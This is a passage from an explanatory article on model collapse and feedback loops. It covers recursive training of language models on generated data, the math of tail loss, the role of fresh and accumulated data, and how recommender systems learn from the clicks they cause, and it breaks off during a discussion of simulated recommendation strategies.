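# Model collapse and the decline of online information: how far the analogy holds

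## What a feedback loop in an information system is

Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content, and eventually of accuracy, in a series of AI models, each trained on output from the previous one. Computer scientists began to describe it in the early 2020s, as text and images from such models spread across the web, where developers collect their training material. The idea soon spread beyond computing. People also pass on what they take in from others, and feeds, encyclopedias and search engines all carry copies of copies. In *Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?*, published on the Blog of the APA in 2024, John Basl and Omri Leshem compared model collapse with echo chambers, communities whose members learn to distrust outside sources. They added that the analogy "surely needs refinement and validation". Refining and validating it requires terms that apply equally well to software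 and people.

Engineers distinguish an open-loop system, where signals go in at one end and leave at the other, from a closed-loop system, where some of the output returns as input. The returning path is the feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction to sort the loops that arise in automated decisions. One of its examples is a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so more and more of the developer's new recordings come from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers.

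Pagan and colleagues define a feedback loop more strictly than everyday usage does. A system that retrains on data its decisions did not affect has a memory, but no loop through its training data. A hiring program that learns only how its own picks turned out does have such a loop, because its decisions determine which data it receives. A closed loop is not necessarily a fault. A thermostat, for example, uses one to keep a room's temperature steady. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops in decision systems can reinforce, preserve or even reduce a bias.

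### How models, feeds and readers learn

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), given the words so far. Developers gather huge amounts of text, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and train the model on the rest. At each position the model predicts the next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network, called "weights", to give the word that actually came next a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ over the whole collection. This formula doesn't include whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence repeated on a thousand pages changes the weights just as a true one would, while a fact that appears on only one page barely changes them. To write, the model draws a word according to its probabilities,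 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

That is pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a later stage, post-training, in which the model is rewarded for answers that people prefer, or for answers in mathematics and programming that a computer can check. Such checks add a judgement that the original text did not contain. Developers also use synthetic data, which is data generated by a model or simulation. In distillation, for example, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Because learning from another model's output is routine and often works very well, any cause of model collapse must be more specific than that.

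A recommender system learns from behaviour instead of text. It uses a record of what users clicked, bought or watched to predict how each user would respond to each item. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides the cycle into collection (from users to data), learning (from data to model) and serving (from model back to users). On social media the serving stage is the feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. Software selects candidate posts, scores each one by its predicted performance, and arranges them in a sequence, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements. X, formerly Twitter, published its feed code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that it ranks posts by predicted probability of engagement, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language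 models. Users can only respond to what they see, so a post that never appears collects no clicks, and nobody can tell from the click record alone whether users didn't want it or didn't see it.

People get much of what they know about history, science and one another from testimony, or what others tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists an open dispute over whether testimony can generate knowledge or only transmit it. If it can only transmit knowledge, a community that did nothing but read its own writings could at best keep the knowledge it started with.

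People also tend to judge a repeated statement as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, researchers have observed it in people aged 5 to 80, and with trivia, fake headlines, rumours and marketing claims. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that people who choose mostly reliable sources will meet true statements more often than false ones, so familiarity is some evidence of truth unless someone, such as an advertiser, repeats claims on purpose. As the paper's title indicates, the effect disappears when people concentrate on accuracy. Readers can also ask who is making a claim or check it themselves. A model in pre-training can do neither, and relies on whatever filtering its developers did beforehand.

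### The loop in five parts

All of these learners fit the same pattern. Producers make items, such as sentences, posts or songs, which go into a shared pool. A rule then selects from the pool. This can be a web crawler and its filters, a ranking formula, an editor, or a friend's habit of forwarding jokes. Consumers learn only from the selected items, then produce items of their own, which join the pool. One full cycle is a generation. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop in recommender systems, where users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices become training data in turn.

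Information also enters the loop from outside when someone takes a measurement, runs an experiment, witnesses an accident, or joins the group with experience from elsewhere. Fresh data is material that comes from observing or thinking about the world rather than copying from the loop.

A toy calculation, with invented numbers, gives a feel for how much depends on it. Suppose that in each generation the pool consists of copies of the previous pool, and that copying garbles a share $c$ of the true statements into false ones, which nobody repairs. Suppose also that a share $a$ of each new pool is fresh and true. The false share $e$ then follows

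$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,[\,e_t + c\,(1-e_t)\,].$$

With $c$ at 2% and no fresh material, a pool that starts out clean is 18% false after ten generations and 64% false after fifty, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If one-tenth of the material is fresh, the false share levels off at about 15%.

Selection can have a similar effect to fresh material. If no fresh material enters the pool, but each round a filter removes one in five of the false statements and copies of the surviving statements replace them, the false share settles near 8%. However, the filter needs some way to tell false statements from true ones, and it can hardly get that from the pool alone. A good selection rule is often another way to bring in outside information.

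In practice the line between inside and outside can be hard to draw. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners who follow the recommender with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves. The simulated users make these "autonomous" choices from a list that is 40% globally popular items, 40% items from their own history and 20% random unfamiliar items. After the first round, the recommender has influenced both popularity and personal history, so only the random 20% is plainly independent of it.

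### Three meanings of quality

Someone who complains that the internet is getting worse may mean that more of it is false, that it all sounds the same, or that it no longer helps. These complaints are about accuracy, variety and usefulness, and a feedback loop can reduce one of these qualities without affecting the others.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found significant links between AI text and some measures of quality but not others, a pattern that a single quality score would have hidden. They drew monthly samples of English-language websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and estimated how much of each sample AI had written or helped to write. In months with more AI text, the sites were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004) and more positive in tone (0.56, p = 0.0003). AI text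 had no significant link with the rate of factually incorrect statements (−0.19, p = 0.27) or with similarity of writing style (0.24, p = 0.17), although most of the American adults they surveyed believed that both accuracy and individual style were suffering. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on style. The AI share also grew over the period, so other changes to the web in those years might account for part of the two links they did find.

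The variety in what one person consumes also differs from the variety across a population. If everyone listens to the same fifty artists, each listener has fairly broad taste, but the population as a whole has narrow taste. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared simulations with weaker and stronger recommender influence, stronger influence could go with more variety for each person, while demand across all users often became more concentrated. Within a simulation, with the influence held fixed, each person's variety fell over time. A finding of "more diversity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose diversity was measured and what it was compared with.

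Usefulness is the hardest to measure, and platforms mostly rely on likes, comments and viewing time instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's researchers knew of no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it can record how long the user was willing to watch each one. This measures viewing time very well, but it doesn't show whether the user was glad to have watched. A system that optimises for such measures can improve its own figures for years without anyone finding out whether users were glad to have seen what it showed them.

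### What an analogy can claim

The claim that social media is suffering from model collapse could mean three things, each needing different evidence: that the feedback loops in social media and model training look alike, that the same process drives both, or that one loop feeds the other.

Resemblance is the easiest to establish. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, even if the elements themselves are not alike. By that standard, anything that fits the five-part structure resembles anything else that fits it, but very little follows from the resemblance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha retells an example about swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" have the same logical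 properties. Everything bears the relation to itself, if A bears it to B then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

Claiming that two domains share a process is a much stronger claim. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations of an analogy, the similarities between two domains, from the "vertical" relations, which connect facts within a single domain, typically as cause and effect. Bartha bases his two tests on vertical relations. First, the better-understood domain must show a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the other domain, with no critical difference to prevent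 it. For example, physicists had great success treating heat as a fluid until they discovered that heat is not conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

Applying the tests to model collapse means identifying which training step causes the loss, then checking whether people or platforms have a counterpart of that step. The best evidence would be an intervention that works in both cases, such as fresh data that slows the loss among both models and readers. Without such evidence, an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible enough to test. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, then suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too and called for an experiment.

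The claim that one loop feeds another is a claim about where material goes, not an analogy, and it can be true of two loops that have nothing else in common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), for example, claims that because the crawlable web is a main input for training language models, earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of later ones. To support such a claim, researchers can trace the material and then compare a model that was trained on it with one that was not. Finding AI text on the web does not by itself show damage, since developers filter what they collect. Dolezal and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether the harm occurs only when a model trains on its own lineage's output, or also when it trains on a mixture of many models' output.

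Material is harder to trace when it passes through people. Pedreschi and colleagues call for recording, at every turn of the loop, what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the system was retrained on those reactions. Only such records would show how the system and its users influence each other. Platforms own the data and rarely release it, so researchers often use simulations instead. They can repeat and vary these at will, but the results follow from the assumptions built into the simulations.

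### Four questions for every case

Researchers in cultural evolution analyse how ideas and customs spread in terms of variation, transmission and selection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are now changing all three at once. Similar concerns, plus one about loss, lead to four questions about any feedback loop: what is copied, what selects it, what comes in from outside, and what is lost?

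Predictive policing, which Pedreschi and colleagues discuss, is a good example. In a simulation by Ensign and colleagues, software sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they discover there go back into the software as data. The loop copies the record of discovered crime, and its selection rule is the deployment of officers. Real offences enter from outside the loop, but mostly where an officer is present to notice them. The loop loses an accurate picture of the districts that patrols seldom visit, and in the long run the simulated map of crime no longer matched the historical one. Ensign's team proposed changing only the selection rule, so that as discovered crimes from a district enter the data, the chance of sending another patrol there goes down.

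## Language models trained on their own output

In the simplest case of model collapse, developers train the first model on human text and later models only on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* study that made the subject widely known, describes two stages of decline. In early model collapse, the model loses the tail of the distribution, meaning rare items such as uncommon words, facts or views. In late model collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and often much less variety.

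"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" attributes the decline to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which arises because every training set is a finite sample and misses some rare items by chance. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the data however much of it there is, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best weights. Sampling does new damage in every generation, whereas an expressivity error on its own does damage only once, because the second model can represent whatever the first one could.

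### A die and a bell curve

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates sampling error with a fair die. If ten rolls contain no 2 and someone reweights the die to match them, the chance of a 2 becomes zero, and no later round of rolling and reweighting can bring it back. Ten rolls of a fair die contain no 2 about 16% of the time, and they miss at least one face about 73% of the time.

On average, the reweighting leaves each face's chance unchanged. But a face whose chance reaches zero can't return, so the number of faces can only fall, and eventually one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that the same happens with any finite list of outcomes, and that each outcome's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. The tail disappears first because a sample is more likely to miss a rare item. An item expected once per sample is missing from 37% of samples, while one expected ten times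 is missing from about one in 22,000.

A simple measure of the die's variety is the chance that two rolls show different faces. With $n$ rolls per generation, this chance shrinks on average by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each time. The same factor appears when the data are numbers from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Draw $n$ numbers, fit a new curve by maximum likelihood (choose the curve that makes the sample most probable), draw the next $n$ numbers from that curve, and repeat. The fitted variance $v$ is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the distances come out slightly too small, and the expected variance after $t$ generations is

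$$\mathbb{E}[v_t] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t v_0.$$

With $n = 100$, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, and 100 generations leave about 37%. The tail shrinks far more. A value at least three standard deviations from the original mean has a 1-in-370 chance at the start, but a 1-in-1.4-million chance under a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected formula in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. With the correction, the average variance over many runs stays constant, but only because a few runs with very large variance offset the shrinking variance in all the others.

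### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training successive language models on generated text, using OPT-125m, a small model that Meta released in 2022. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia text. Then they gave it each 64-token block of that text, had it write the next 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the results. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, though much less when each generation also received a random 10% of the original text.

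The samples also got worse over successive generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture but muddled the dates. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Every prompt was human text, which slowed the loss of information by bringing some of the original back in at each generation. But the team generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, and favouring probable text speeds up the loss. The team also tried penalising repeated phrases, in case repetition was the cause, and the later models did even worse.

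### Replacing data and accumulating it

In most of the early studies, each generation's synthetic data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulating data, where each generation's output is added to the original data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed stock of text, which didn't have to be written by humans.

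A linear model shows why the two policies differ. Each generation fits a straight-line relation with $d$ inputs to $T$ examples whose answers contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted line then supplies new answers, with new noise, for the next generation. Call the first model's test error $E_1$, which equals $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$. If the data replace one another, the test error after $n$ generations is

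$$E_{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1,$$

a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If the data accumulate, they prove that

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1.$$

Under replacement, each generation's noise adds to the squared error in full. Under accumulation, generation $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the pool it joins, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times that of the first model under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The growth of the pool explains only part of this difference. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the squared error still rises without limit, though slowly, reaching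 about five times its starting value after 100 generations.

Even when accumulation keeps the error bounded, the result can be poor. After 100 generations, the training set is 100 times larger and the model is somewhat worse than at the start, whereas 100 times as much real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) explain in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that samples that all derive from one batch of real data can't contain more information than that batch. Accumulation also doesn't always protect the tail. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly, and that models trained on accumulated data kept major differences between faces but stopped producing details such as glasses.

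Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that maximum-likelihood training on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, if some standard assumptions hold and the samples are large enough. They also construct artificial cases that violate the assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

### What counts as collapse

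Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers. Three concern the average error: that it rises catastrophically, that it rises at all, or that it rises without limit. Four describe a change in the shape of the output: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or the model produces things that the real data would never contain. Under the eighth, collapse has occurred when additional data stop bringing the usual improvement.

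Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as showing that collapse was avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that in a preprint version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This is a real loss of quality, but not the runaway failure that many news reports described.

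Differing definitions of collapse also explain why one result looks alarming beside the finding on accumulation. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes work by Dohmatob and colleagues on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Collapse here means that extra data no longer help. An error that stays within 1.64 times its starting value, however much data is added, therefore counts as collapse under this definition but not under Gerstgrasser's.

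The disappearance of the tail is the most useful of the eight definitions of model collapse for a comparison with feeds and encyclopedias, because people fear losing rare facts and minority views from them. Schaeffer and colleagues think the more dramatic predictions rest on implausible assumptions, but they consider the loss of the tail a real threat.

### How little fresh data is enough

In May 2026, King's College London announced that a single data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases" (*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, 2026). The research first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Lost in Retraining*, by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, and was published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author. It concerns exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and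 the weighted die.

The proof starts from the fact that, as with the die, the expected value of each average in the data stays the same from one generation to the next. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. If the possible values are bounded, it drifts randomly until no variation is left. An outside data point pulls the model only slightly back towards the truth, but the random drift per generation is also tiny when the sample is large. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the pull and the drift can balance however large the sample is.

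The announcement leaves out two qualifications. The outside data point must be added in every round of retraining, so one real example at the start does not prevent collapse. The outcome in the preprint also depends on the details of the model and on where the outside data come from. A prior, meaning a built-in assumption about which parameter values are plausible, prevents collapse in some models, but not in one of the preprint's examples, where the model estimates how often a random event occurs.

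Avoiding collapse also doesn't make the model accurate. In the same example, with a true average of 10 events and one real observation in each round, the balance between pull and drift leaves the model's estimate fluctuating around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, even if each round also contains a million synthetic observations. Averaging two real observations would be just as accurate. Large language models are a very different kind of system, and according to King's College London, the group still has to test its principles on larger models such as neural networks.

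He and colleagues calculate how much weight to give real and synthetic data when each round brings a new batch of real data and an equal amount of synthetic data. The best weight for the real data is about 62%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For the simplest task, estimating an average, this weighting reduces the squared error to 62% of what the new real batch would give alone, compared with 67% if both halves count equally. The synthetic data help because they carry information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. When there is far more synthetic data than real data, mixing them without weights can produce a much larger error than the best weighting would.

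### Copies that lose and copies that go stale

All these results take the supply of fresh data as given, and most assume a world that doesn't change. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) drops both assumptions, using theories about how human cultures pass on skills. Imperfect copying can make a small population gradually lose its most difficult skills, even in a fixed world. When the world changes, knowledge may also go out of date, however accurately it was copied.

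Le puts both into one equation. Let $q_t$ be the share of some kind of knowledge, such as rare words or minor facts, that generation $t$ holds. Fresh data supply an item with probability $\phi$. Otherwise the model can get it only from the previous generation's output, which passes it on with probability $\sigma$ (no longer the noise of the linear model). Meanwhile the item becomes false with probability $u$. So

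$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t,$$

and setting $q_{t+1} = q_t$ gives the level at which the series settles:

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}.$$

If $\phi$ is zero, this level is zero whenever copying is imperfect or the world changes. Suppose instead that fresh data supply 40% of the items. If copying loses one item in ten and nothing in the world changes, the models settle at 87%. They also settle at 87% if copying is perfect but one item in ten changes each generation. The other 13% of items are missing in the first case, whereas in the second the models give answers that used to be true. A user may notice a missing answer more easily than an outdated one.

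#### Word counts and genetic drift

For the fixed world, Le trained series of word-trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, over twelve generations and five runs. Le then counted how many rare words, those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent, were left in the training text compared with the start. The results for Darwin were:

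| Training text in each generation | Rare words left | Prediction from neutral drift | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| All past text kept | 1.00 | – | – | 1.3 |

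Without fresh text, four in five rare words disappeared. With 30% fresh text, three-quarters survived, although the fresh text alone contained only 40% of the rare words. The rest survived in the synthetic text, which preserved some, but not all, of the words that earlier fresh data had introduced.

The predictions come from population genetics. In neutral drift, each generation draws its genes at random from the one before, rare variants die out by chance, and immigrants bring some of them back. The die is also a population of this kind, with ten members and no immigration. For the language models, words take the place of genes and fresh text takes the place of immigrants, so the calculation uses only word counts. Its predictions were within 0.03 of the results in every generation, under all of these conditions, for both books. A trigram model is little more than a table of word counts,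 though, so the close match is unsurprising.

OPT-125m is a harder test, and drift alone doesn't explain its results. Le fine-tuned it for ten generations, restarting from Meta's original weights each time, without human prompts or a search for likely text. On synthetic text alone, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, but 59% of the rare words survived, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Le suspected that the original weights kept supplying words that the training text had lost. To check this, Le collected abstracts of language-technology papers written after Meta had trained the model. Le then compared lineages that restarted from Meta's weights with lineages that inherited the previous generation's weights. With 30% fresh text, the restarted lineages levelled off, while the inheriting ones became steadily worse at predicting rare words. Keeping an old copy of a model can therefore limit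 this kind of loss, much as keeping old data can.

#### Facts that change

To simulate a changing world, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and wrote training text that mentioned some of them hundreds of times and others about once. Between generations, each person moved with a set probability. Le then asked OPT-125m where everyone lived. When 30% of the text was fresh and nobody moved, lineages that restarted from Meta's weights each generation got 19% right, while those that inherited the previous generation's weights got 65%. A lineage trained only on fresh text got 55%. Inheriting weights helped here because Meta's weights contained nothing about these people, and each generation could add to what the previous one had learned.

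When 40% of the people moved in each generation, the restarted lineages fell to 12% and the inheriting ones to 28%, while the all-fresh lineage stayed at 53%. The inheriting models retained outdated facts as well as current ones. They named a former city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarted models and at most 3% for the all-fresh ones.

Le measured $\phi$ and $\sigma$ in the world where nobody moved, then used them to predict what would happen at each rate of moving. For people whom the text mentioned rarely or only a few times, the restarted lineages came within about 0.03 of the predictions on average. For the most-mentioned people, some predictions were off by as much as 0.7, because knowledge of them hardly declined in the static world and Le couldn't separate the two parameters. The equation also fit the inheriting lineages poorly, since new facts overwrite old ones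 directly in the weights. The experiment identifies a mechanism, but it used one kind of fact, a few sentence templates and a very small model, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a commercial model would go stale.

The kind of change in the source also matters. When Le replaced the Wikipedia text with different passages in every generation, OPT-125m kept almost exactly the same share of current rare words as when the text stayed the same. New vocabulary doesn't make old vocabulary false in the way that a change of address makes the old address false.

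### Why filtering for likely text speeds up the loss

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. An obvious filter keeps the text that looks most natural, as measured by the probability a language model assigns to it. Le compares this with conformist copying, in which people copy common behaviour at a rate even higher than its frequency. A rare word lowers the probability of its sentence, so the filter tends to remove that sentence. The word then appears less often in the next model's training data, that model assigns it a lower probability, and sentences containing it become even more likely to be removed in the next round.

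In the OPT-125m lineages, Le generated twice as much text as needed and kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The output had 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 under random selection. For the trigram models, this filter did no more harm than discarding text at random, probably because their probabilities differ less sharply between whole sentences. But a filter that scored text with a separate model trained on human writing removed nearly all the rare words from the trigram models' output too.

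Sampling settings can unintentionally filter a model's output. One such setting, temperature, controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperature among the choices that remove rare items from generated text, and in the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a lower temperature made the error rise faster under replacement. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and the alternative 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model samples in proportion to the squares of these probabilities, so the alternative appears 1.2% of the time. If the next model learns this perfectly and the developer uses the same setting, the alternative falls to 0.015%. A larger dataset reduces random sampling error, but it would not prevent this loss, which comes from the temperature setting.

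When Le reversed the rule in the trigram models and favoured sentences with rare words, more than half of the rare words survived in the Darwin text. But perplexity rose faster than with no filter, because the reversed rule also kept the mistakes around those words. A better filter checks the text against something outside the loop, for example by running a program or looking up a fact. Le calls this a critical filter but tested only filters based on resemblance, so Le's evidence that it works comes from other people's experiments.

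### Models that learn from one another

The web contains the output of many models, so a developer who collects new text will pick up other companies' output as well as text from earlier versions of its own model. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested this with pairs and trios of small models in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* In the pairs, one model began with science questions and the other with school mathematics, and both also trained on the same collection of books. In each generation, both models added new text to a common pool that both then trained on.

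When half of each training set was old human data and half came from the pool, the models got better at each other's subject without getting noticeably worse at their own. With Llama 3.2 models of 3 billion parameters, the science model's error on mathematics fell from 1.8 to 1.2 over eight generations, and the mathematics model's error on science fell from 3.5 to 2.6. When the models trained only on the old human data, these errors rose slightly. Neither model trained on the other's private data, so the improvement must have come from the generated text. That text is fresh data in a limited sense, since it gave each model information that the other already had.

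Exchanging text through a shared pool also made the models in Vu and colleagues' experiments more alike. On the science questions, the similarity of their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical in meaning. Without the shared pool, it fell slightly, to 0.70. Growing similarity across a population is called homogenisation. It limits how long the exchange stays useful, because models that give the same answers cannot learn anything new from each other. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) states in its title that differences between models protect against the narrowing of knowledge.

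The mixture of authors did not protect the models without the old human data. When they trained only on text from the pool, each got worse at its own subject, just as a model does when it trains on its own output.

### Deployed models

None of these experiments involved a model that the public uses, and deployed models have kept improving even though AI-written text has been accumulating on the web since late 2022. The research on accumulation suggests that this is because developers keep their old data. Vu and colleagues found that early versions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models used the same or similar datasets from one version to the next, with new material added. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. The worst predictions assume that new data fully replaces the old, which no developer is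 known to do.

Developers also choose much of their synthetic data deliberately, rather than collecting it indiscriminately from the web. The Phi models, for example, learned partly from "textbooks" that other models had written. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarking and rules on synthetic data among the usual responses, along with, "in some cases, blissful ignorance". It proves that precautions of this kind can work in an abstract model of language learning, but that they fail under some conditions.

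Rising test scores rule out a general collapse, but they are weak evidence about the tail. If rare questions make up 1% of a test and a model goes from answering half of them to answering none, its overall score drops by half a percentage point, which a small gain on common questions would hide. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that generative models are already losing diversity. Recursive training is only one possible cause. Training a model to give the answers people prefer could also narrow its output, and could do so within a single generation.

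A developer could separate the causes by training two otherwise identical models, one on a recent web crawl and one on the same crawl without its AI-written pages, and comparing them on rare facts. Outsiders can't easily do this for the largest models because they would need to know what is in the training data. Vu and colleagues found that developers have mostly stopped publishing that information since 2023.

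## Recommender systems that learn from the clicks they cause

Recommender systems learn from people's clicks, so each generation of their data records new human behaviour. But people can click only on what the system shows them, and the system selects those items based on earlier clicks.

Suppose a video site has two new videos, and half of all viewers would click on each. The site first shows each video to ten people. By chance, six click on the first and four on the second. If the site then shows only the video with the higher click rate, thousands more people see the first one, and its rate settles near 50%. The second video's rate stays at 40% because nobody sees it again. A larger sample makes a language model less likely to lose a rare word, but a larger audience doesn't correct the second video's rate, because all the additional clicks are on the video the site already favours.

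The next version of the system trains on these clicks and favours the first video from the start. Seeing more of something may also change how much people like it, in which case the system is measuring tastes that it partly produced.

### When exposure changes taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled this further step. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, described a user's interest in an item by a number $\mu$, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In the simplest version, each showing changes interest according to

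$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b,$$

where $k$ is the strength of the reinforcement and $b$ is a constant push in one direction. With $k = 0.05$, $b = 0$ and a starting interest of 1, interest after 50 showings is $1.05^{50}$, or about 11.5. From a starting interest of −1 it falls to about −11.5, so dislike grows just as quickly. If $k$ is −0.05 instead, the user tires of the item, and an interest of 1 shrinks to 0.08.

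More generally, each showing multiplies the distance between the user's interest and a balance point, $-b/k$, by $1+k$. Interest moves ever further from that point if $k$ is positive and settles toward it if $k$ is between −2 and 0. Values below −2 would make a user swing between ever stronger liking and loathing. The team worked with theory and synthetic data, and did not estimate $k$ from real users.

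Jiang and colleagues call the runaway case an "echo chamber", but it involves one person and one item, with no community and no distrust of outsiders. "Reinforced interest" is a clearer name. They say that interest degenerates if it moves without limit from where it began, and they distinguish two forms. Writing $\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert$ for the total distance between a user's present and original interests across all items, the definitions are

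$$\text{weak: } \limsup_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty, \qquad \text{strong: } \lim_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty.$$

Under weak degeneracy, interest keeps reaching new extremes but may return to normal in between. Under strong degeneracy, it leaves for good.

Weak degeneracy follows if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest that rose or fell at the toss of a coin would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is not evidence that exposure reinforces interest. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, the change in interest at each step has a maximum size and interest that is already extreme keeps moving further in the same direction on average. Both results concern an item that the user keeps seeing forever. For such an item, a system can change only how fast interest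 drifts.

### Five ways of choosing what to show

To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items. At each step the system showed the user five items. The probability of a click rose with the user's interest in the item, from 50% at an interest of 0 to 73% at 1 and almost 100% at 11.5. Clicking on an item added a small fixed amount to the user's interest in it, and ignoring the item subtracted the same amount. The amount differed between items and was negative for some, so clicking on those made the user less interested in them.

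The team tested five systems, two of which had exact information that no real system has. The team then repeated the test with a supply of new items.

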